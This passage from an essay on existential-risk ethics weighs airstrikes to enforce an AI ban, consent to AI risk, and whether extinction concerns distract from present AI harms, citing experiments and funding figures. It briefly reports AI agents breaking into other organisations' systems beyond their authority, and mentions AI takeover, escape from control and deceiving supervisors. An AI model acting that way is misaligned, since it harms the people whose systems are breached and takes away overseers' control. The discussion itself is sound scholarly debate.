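Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) discusses pre-emptive action against a country that insists on developing a technology capable of destroying the world, such as tiny robots that could consume the biosphere. In Bostrom's view, deciding to go ahead would itself be an act of aggression, and other states could be justified in violating that country's sovereignty.

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to AI in an essay for *Time* magazine in March 2023. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on training the largest AI models, with no exception for governments or armies. He wrote that states should track the sale of advanced chips and be willing to destroy a forbidden data centre in a country outside the agreement by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. States would announce this policy in advance, so that a country could avoid an attack by not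 building the data centre. He did not call for a nuclear first strike or for violence by private individuals.

Yudkowsky thinks that if anyone builds superhuman AI under present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone alive will die, so his argument doesn't depend on trillions of future people or a one-in-a-million chance. Suppose that enforcing a ban on building it carries a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills five billion people, or 50 million expected deaths. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, enforcement is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points. If enforcement would remove a tenth of the risk from AI, someone who puts that risk at 90 per cent would expect it to save 720 million lives, while someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent would expect it to save only eight million and should oppose it.

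People who agree about the value of survival can therefore disagree about the airstrike. A defender of the strike can add that states ultimately back every law with force, and that a credible threat might never have to be carried out. But the threat could fail, and most of the people killed in a resulting war would have had no part in building the data centre.

### Rules against serious harm

Rule consequentialists can reply to such cases that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. A rule that allowed mass killing to remove a one-in-a-million risk would be disastrous, and would probably cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Any country with an advanced virus laboratory could become a target, and if it also had nuclear weapons it would have a reason to strike first.

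Other consequentialists judge individual acts by their results but think we should follow firm rules because we are bad at recognising exceptions. A president who concludes that killing 83 million people would save humanity is much more likely to have faulty intelligence, or advisers who want a war, than to have found a real exception.

If the stakes are as large as claimed, this reply only partly succeeds. Even if only one in 100 reports like the CIA's is true, with 10¹⁶ lives at stake each attack still saves 100 million expected lives, more than the 83 million it takes. The possibility of killing those people for nothing is therefore not enough to rule out the attack. But if the attack also raises the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million, for example by making a wider war more likely, it no longer saves lives on balance.

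On this reply, the rule against mass killing stands mainly because obeying it helps to prevent extinction, and the deaths of everyone in Germany count for much less. The reply is also weakest where a leader could act secretly against people who can't retaliate. A rule consequentialist would still refuse to break the rule in that case. If asked why she should follow it when she is sure that breaking it would do more good, she can answer that people who commit atrocities are often sure they are doing more good.

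### Side constraints

Many non-consequentialists think the president must not attack even if the calculation is correct. The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "side constraint" for a limit on what we may do to people in pursuit of any goal. If killing an innocent person violates such a constraint, we may not do it even to prevent several other killings. The duty that Greaves and MacAskill defend allows for such constraints.

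Most people who accept constraints think it is permissible to break them when enough is at stake, and very large numbers of future lives could then justify doing so. If we treat each killing as being as bad as failing to save 1,000 people, destroying Germany is as bad as failing to save 83 billion people, so the ten billion expected lives from Bostrom's Earth-only estimate don't justify it. But his estimate of 10³² lives for biological humans in space gives 10²⁶ expected lives, which would again justify the attack. To forbid it, we would have to treat each killing as being as bad as failing to save more than 10¹⁸ people.

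An absolute constraint avoids this problem, but it would forbid the president from killing one innocent hostage to stop the lunatic, even if the lunatic were otherwise certain to succeed and the hostage would then die along with everyone else.

A better constraint might depend on what would otherwise happen to the victims. Without the attack, each person in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of dying from the doomsday weapon, but the attack would certainly kill them all. We could forbid killing people who would otherwise probably live, with an exception for those who would almost certainly die anyway. This constraint doesn't depend on how many people might live in the future, so no estimate of that number can override it.

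A constraint against harming people is harder to apply to risks. Every airline puts people on the ground in slight danger, and a rule against all such risks would prohibit most of modern life. An airstrike on an illegal data centre might kill a few workers and create a small danger for billions of people. Someone who accepts constraints has to decide how large a risk she may impose on others and who can authorise it.

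### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at research centres on existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge, criticised the field from within. They argue that its most influential writers combine total utilitarianism and strong longtermism with transhumanism, the view that it would be valuable for people to become something more than human. They call this the techno-utopian approach. Cremer and Kemp cite one survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and total utilitarians are only some of those. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of respondents were men. Most of the field worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money came from technology billionaires.

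They concede that an unusual view can be true. But they worry that a small group is advising governments about risks that everyone faces, and that the group's values affect what counts as a risk. Under Bostrom's early definitions, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it lives fairly and sustainably for another billion years without major technological progress, an outcome many people would call a success. An estimate of existential risk can therefore include the chance of a future that its author merely dislikes.

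Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, seems more neutral. He wants humanity to make itself safe and then spend a long time deciding what to do with its future. Belfield thinks this answers the charge of bias, since people could decide never to leave Earth or change their biology. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't know when we are safe until we know which futures would be a loss. They are right about dystopias and permanent stagnation, but their criticism applies much less to extinction, which people with very different values want to avoid.

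Studying catastrophes can also make other dangers worse, because fear helps governments take emergency powers. Cremer and Kemp point out that the United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and that the nuclear threat helped to justify giving the president alone the power to launch a nuclear war. They also cite research that found more deaths in natural disasters where governments had used more emergency provisions, even allowing for the severity of the disaster. This is a reason not to assume that harsher measures make people safer, though it doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths.

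They want researchers to study how likely extinction is separately from how bad it would be, state their moral assumptions openly, and learn from climate science and disaster research. They also want a more diverse field, and citizens' assemblies to examine its policy proposals before a wider public approves them. They think ordinary citizens would be extremely unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny increase in the chance of a utopia in space.

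Democracy is an imperfect safeguard, however. An elected Congress passed the Patriot Act, and Germans have no vote in American elections. Future people can't vote anywhere, so a majority might accept a danger that mostly threatens them. Cremer and Kemp also think the field dismisses bans on dangerous technology too quickly, and point to the 1976 treaty against using the weather as a weapon, which seems to have discouraged research. Yudkowsky's essay is an exception, but it shows that enforcing a ban may require some of the surveillance and force that worry Cremer and Kemp.

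### The risk nobody agreed to

The companies that build AI also face a problem of consent. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing you and two members of your family. The driver asks your permission, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was then about to release GPT-5 and had asked almost none of the eight billion people it might endanger.

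By the same arithmetic as the $100 million comparison, a release that raises the risk of extinction by one in a million kills 8,000 living people in expectation, as many as the programme saves. Some people would accept a far larger risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would not stop AI development if its risk of causing extinction were below 2 per cent, because AI might save us from other dangers. Leaving that benefit aside, a 2 per cent risk amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Häggström adds that if we accepted this risk separately for every new model, extinction would soon be more likely than survival. At 2 per cent per model, this would happen after 35 releases.

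He doesn't think developers need everyone's individual consent, because a single refusal could then stop any large engineering project. He asks instead for democratic consent, from well-informed voters in elections where the risk from AI is a central issue. In August 2025 he saw no such consent. In his reply to Bostrom's 2026 paper, he extends a similar demand to the whole world.

Developers can answer that a ban also affects people without their consent, including patients who might have lived to benefit from better medicine. That is a good reason to let those patients vote too, but it doesn't entitle a company to decide for them. National elections would not be enough either, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies and about 96 per cent of the world's people live outside the United States.

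## Whether concern about extinction draws attention and money from present harms

The distraction claim is that attention to extinction risk from AI draws concern, money or regulation away from present harms, including poverty, disease and the damage that existing AI systems do. This is an empirical claim, and someone can think it wrong to neglect people suffering now without knowing whether the claim is true. A total utilitarian could accept the claim and think the loss worthwhile. Someone who counts only people alive now has more reason to worry about that loss.

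### Four claims in one

The claim became popular in 2023, around the time of the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. That June, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors thought that talk of doomsday feeds a race between countries to develop AI, attracts investment to technology companies, weakens calls for regulation, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Price and Connelly replied in "Nature and the Machines" (2023) that it is absurd to assume people can't worry about two things at once.

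In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender want regulators to address harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software, instead of existential risk. They call the voluntary commitments that executives made to President Biden in 2023 toothless, and argue that AI companies misdirect regulators with pseudoscientific reports about existential risk. Bender repeated this argument to the BBC in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

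Some critics of the debate also take long-term dangers seriously. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, worries about risks in the short, medium and long term. They object to extreme positions on superintelligence, both hopeful and fearful, because they think these undermine effective regulation.

Together these critics make four claims, about public attention, money, regulation and the interests of AI companies. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A company could profit from talk of doomsday while the public stayed as worried about deepfakes as before, and a research council could move its money to AI safety without any change in public opinion.

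### What headlines do to public concern

The claim about attention is the only one researchers have tested with experiments. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online studies from February to June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results.

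Three groups of participants read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

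If fear of extinction crowds out other worries, people who read headlines about existential risks should rate immediate risks lower. The table shows how reading those headlines changed the average rating. The adjusted P-value is roughly the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05.

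| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
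| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their estimates also rose for six of the seven immediate risks, but only one increase was statistically significant.

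The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is the best evidence for distraction in the three experiments, but it didn't reappear in Study 3, which had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000, each of whom rated every statement instead of one of each kind. The estimate in Study 3 was a rise of 0.11 points. Its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the result is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as Study 2's, but it doesn't exclude a fall of 0.1 or 0.2.

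In Study 3, people also thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. More surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally. A consequentialist would find it hard to agree, since extinction would kill eight billion people, even without counting future generations. But a ten-point scale can't show a difference that large, and people may have given top ratings to anything very bad.

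Hoes cautiously concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically reduce alertness to present problems. The evidence supports this conclusion better than it supports the flat statement in the article's title. Participants read a few headlines once and answered questions soon afterwards, whereas critics are worried about the effects of years of coverage. Participants could also rate every risk as very worrying, but an editor has only one front page, a parliament has a limited number of sitting days, and a funder has a limited budget. Any of them might neglect present harms even if public concern about them never fell.

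Google search data cover a longer period but are weaker evidence about causes. In 2022 and 2023, rising interest in existential risk was associated with a clear change in searches for only four of 14 topics, people and organisations connected with present harms. Searches for copyright and AI ethics fell, while searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose. Many other events also affected searches in those years, including the release of ChatGPT.

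A test that forces people to choose between messages comes closer to the competition for attention that critics describe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, four at a time, and asked which were most and least compelling. They wanted to learn what would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Even among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked only fourth out of six themes.

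A theme this unpopular is unlikely to displace the others in public debate. But the test had only three messages per theme, and wording can matter a great deal. One badly received message about an AI therapist accounted for most of the low score for mental health. The test also did not measure whether hearing about extinction made people care less about jobs.

### What governments did

Politicians and officials might follow the extinction debate even if voters don't. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the critics' argument by listing four effects that the debate is supposed to have:

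- it increases hype and investment;
- technology executives dominate discussions of policy and call for self-regulation;
- companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
- politicians write laws for future systems.

The argument also depends on the premise that a debate with these effects distracts from the harm AI does now. This is its weakest premise, because all four effects could occur without anyone losing protection from that harm. New investment could also fund work on present harms, and a legislature can pass one law for future systems and another against deepfakes.

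Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that the debate causes the four effects. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, and they used it to play down dangers.

One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. His job doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but the paper relies on a handful of examples. The AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023 is an example on the other side. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with dangers related to extinction, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers answered that other international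 bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and lost jobs. That may be right, but a summit has a fixed timetable, so the sessions on extinction took up time that could have gone to other subjects.

Government policy gives less support to the critics. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as well as the dangers of the most powerful models, and President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. If either concern displaced the other in California in 2024, it was concern about present harms that displaced concern about catastrophe. That September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said the bill could burden the state's companies and overlooked smaller systems, which might be just as disruptive.

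A year later Newsom signed laws of both kinds. One requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and the other requires safeguards in companion chatbots, particularly for children. The European Union's AI Act also covers both, with duties for AI used in hiring or policing and separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. We can't know whether these legislatures would have protected people better against discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction, but they were clearly able to address more than one concern.

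### Whether the warnings help AI companies

Some critics think the warnings are meant to distract. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, quote the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference" and suggested that its real aim was to slow or misdirect the AI Act, then still under negotiation.

A company that warns about the dangers of its own technology could make its products sound powerful, and officials who trust it to manage those dangers may accept voluntary promises in place of laws. But the warnings could also frighten the public into demanding much stricter rules. Swoboda and colleagues think this strategy would be too risky for a company to choose deliberately. They also mention a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company's agreements kept employees from warning regulators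 about its technology. A company trying to spread alarm would have no obvious reason to silence its staff.

This evidence weakens the critics' case less than it appears to. A company might welcome general warnings about future machines, which it promises to make safe, and still suppress specific complaints about what it does today. It could also talk about extinction in public while opposing any binding law on the subject.

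Even if the companies do benefit, a self-interested warning can still be true. Much of this dispute is about the size of the risk, which evidence about headlines and laws can't settle. If AI can't cause extinction, as Hanna and Bender believe, regulators waste all the time and money they spend on the possibility, even if none of it would otherwise have helped the victims of existing systems. If the probability is several per cent, some loss of attention to other problems could be justified.

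### When one measure reduces both dangers

Concern about extinction would hardly compete with concern about present harms if those harms could themselves lead to extinction. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is sudden and overwhelming, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. An accumulative one develops gradually, as smaller harms that people usually classify as ethical or social risks add up until they pass a critical threshold.

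Suppose AI-generated lies destroy trust in public institutions, automation impoverishes many people, and essential services come to depend on software nobody fully understands. A society might survive any one of these, but all of them together could leave it unable to respond to a pandemic or prevent a war. Work against misinformation would then lower existential risk, and a consequentialist could count it as part of Δp, the reduction in risk that her money buys.

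It is very uncertain how much addressing present harms would lower the risk of extinction. Gradual damage gives people time to notice and change course, and a society can collapse without humanity dying out. Many present harms also seem unlikely to contribute to either outcome. If faulty software leads the police to arrest the wrong man, that is a serious injustice whether or not it makes collapse more likely.

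A more modest point is that the same institutions can deal with both kinds of danger. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that it is a mistake to see the two as disconnected, and Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, suggest that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues give the example of several teenagers' suicides after long conversations with chatbots, which have led to calls for regulation. Lawmakers could respond by requiring safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability for developers, and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also be useful against a system that could help someone make a biological weapon.

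Work on present harms and work on extinction risks overlap partly because the same institutions do both. An auditor who checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm learns little about whether the underlying model could escape human control. That requires a separate test, with different experts and additional money, though shared institutions reduce the cost.

Trippenbach and colleagues also warn that lawmakers might stop at age limits or symbolic bans, which would do nothing to prevent catastrophes. They want to win public support by focusing on present harms, then use that support to build broader regulation. People who care mainly about present harms, such as bereaved parents, also have reason to be wary, because their allies might leave once they have the audits they wanted.

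Failures of control that harm people today offer a better basis for cooperation. In 2026 AI companies disclosed that agents built on their models, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' computer systems without permission. These intrusions did not come close to threatening humanity, but they had victims, and many researchers on extinction also fear an AI that exceeds its authority to complete a task. Secure testing, prompt disclosure, outside investigation and liability for the damage would help against both present harms and extinction risks, and people can support these measures without first settling how likely extinction is.

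### When the two camps won't work together

Sætra and Danaher think ordinary risk management could help the two sides cooperate. A chemical company risks spills this year and the end of its business model in a few decades, and competent managers plan for both. They rate each risk by its likelihood and impact, then choose whether to tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Their effort should be proportionate to the risk.

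This is sensible advice for a company, but it doesn't settle how to divide a budget between present harms and extinction risks. On such a chart, biased software has a high likelihood and a limited impact, while extinction has a low likelihood and a very high impact. The proportionate effort for each depends on how much worse extinction would be, which depends on whether we count eight billion lives or 10¹⁶.

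Sætra and Danaher report that many critics of the focus on extinction see the choice of which risks to measure as political, because it favours some people's perspectives over others. Bender has said that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, since they arrived late and overlooked years of earlier work. Sætra and Danaher still see a slim chance of a limited truce on matters where both sides want the same thing, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI. Such a truce wouldn't require either side to accept the other's philosophy.

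### Where the aims conflict

The two sides sometimes want incompatible policies. Many researchers who work on present harms favour publishing AI models openly, so that outsiders can examine them for bias and no single company controls them. Someone who fears engineered pandemics may want to keep the most capable models closed, because anyone who can download a model can also try to remove its safeguards. The same person may also want companies to monitor what users ask, which conflicts with privacy.

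Lawmakers also have to choose which systems to regulate. Rules for the largest models cover the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe, but they can miss a small program that wrongly rejects disabled job applicants. Companies face a similar choice about their engineers' time. Swoboda and colleagues concede that cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data could be a priority for reducing present harms yet do nothing about existential risk. Engineers who spend a month cleaning data can't spend that month testing whether a model deceives its supervisors.

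The conflict is clearest when a budget is fixed. If a research council has $10 million for AI, and a study of discrimination in hiring and a study of how to control AI agents would each cost that much, the council can fund only one. But the money for AI safety may instead come from a field unrelated to present harms, such as astronomy, if the council would otherwise have paid for a telescope.

### Whose money pays for the programme

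The available funding figures show no collapse in support for work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after concern about extinction had become front-page news, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. In global health, GiveWell made its record grant for bed nets in May 2026. The American government cut foreign aid deeply in 2025, but not to pay for AI safety.

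None of this shows what these causes would have received if nobody had worried about extinction. The risk of displacement is probably greatest among donors who choose charities by expected value, because they are unusually willing to pay for bed nets and also the most likely to be persuaded by the case for preventing extinction. We can learn almost nothing about these donors from experiments on the general public. A funder such as Coefficient Giving, which divides its money between different outlooks, can also displace global health spending when it increases the share for the long-term future.

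In the $100 million comparison, displacement is complete by design, because every dollar for the extinction programme is a dollar that the foundation doesn't spend on nets. Suppose instead that the programme raises its $100 million from many donors, and that only a share d of the money would otherwise have bought nets. The rest would have gone on things that save no lives. If the programme lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, and only people alive now count, its net effect in lives is

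8,000 − 20,000 × d.

| Share that would have bought nets | Lives lost for lack of nets | Net effect on people alive now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8,000 saved |
| 10% | 2,000 | 6,000 saved |
| 40% | 8,000 | None |
| 100% | 20,000 | 12,000 lost |

Someone who cares only about people alive now should therefore welcome the programme if less than 40 per cent of its money would otherwise have gone to nets. If the programme lowers the risk of extinction by only one in a billion, it saves eight people, and the limit falls to 0.04 per cent. Publicity about extinction might also bring in donors who then give to other causes. If the campaign for the programme attracted an extra $10 million for nets and took no money from other causes, it would save another 2,000 lives.

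On the total view, with 10¹⁴ good lives at stake, the programme saves 100 million lives in expectation, and displacement can lead to the loss of at most 20,000. Someone who accepts those figures could agree that the programme draws attention and money from present harms and still fund it.
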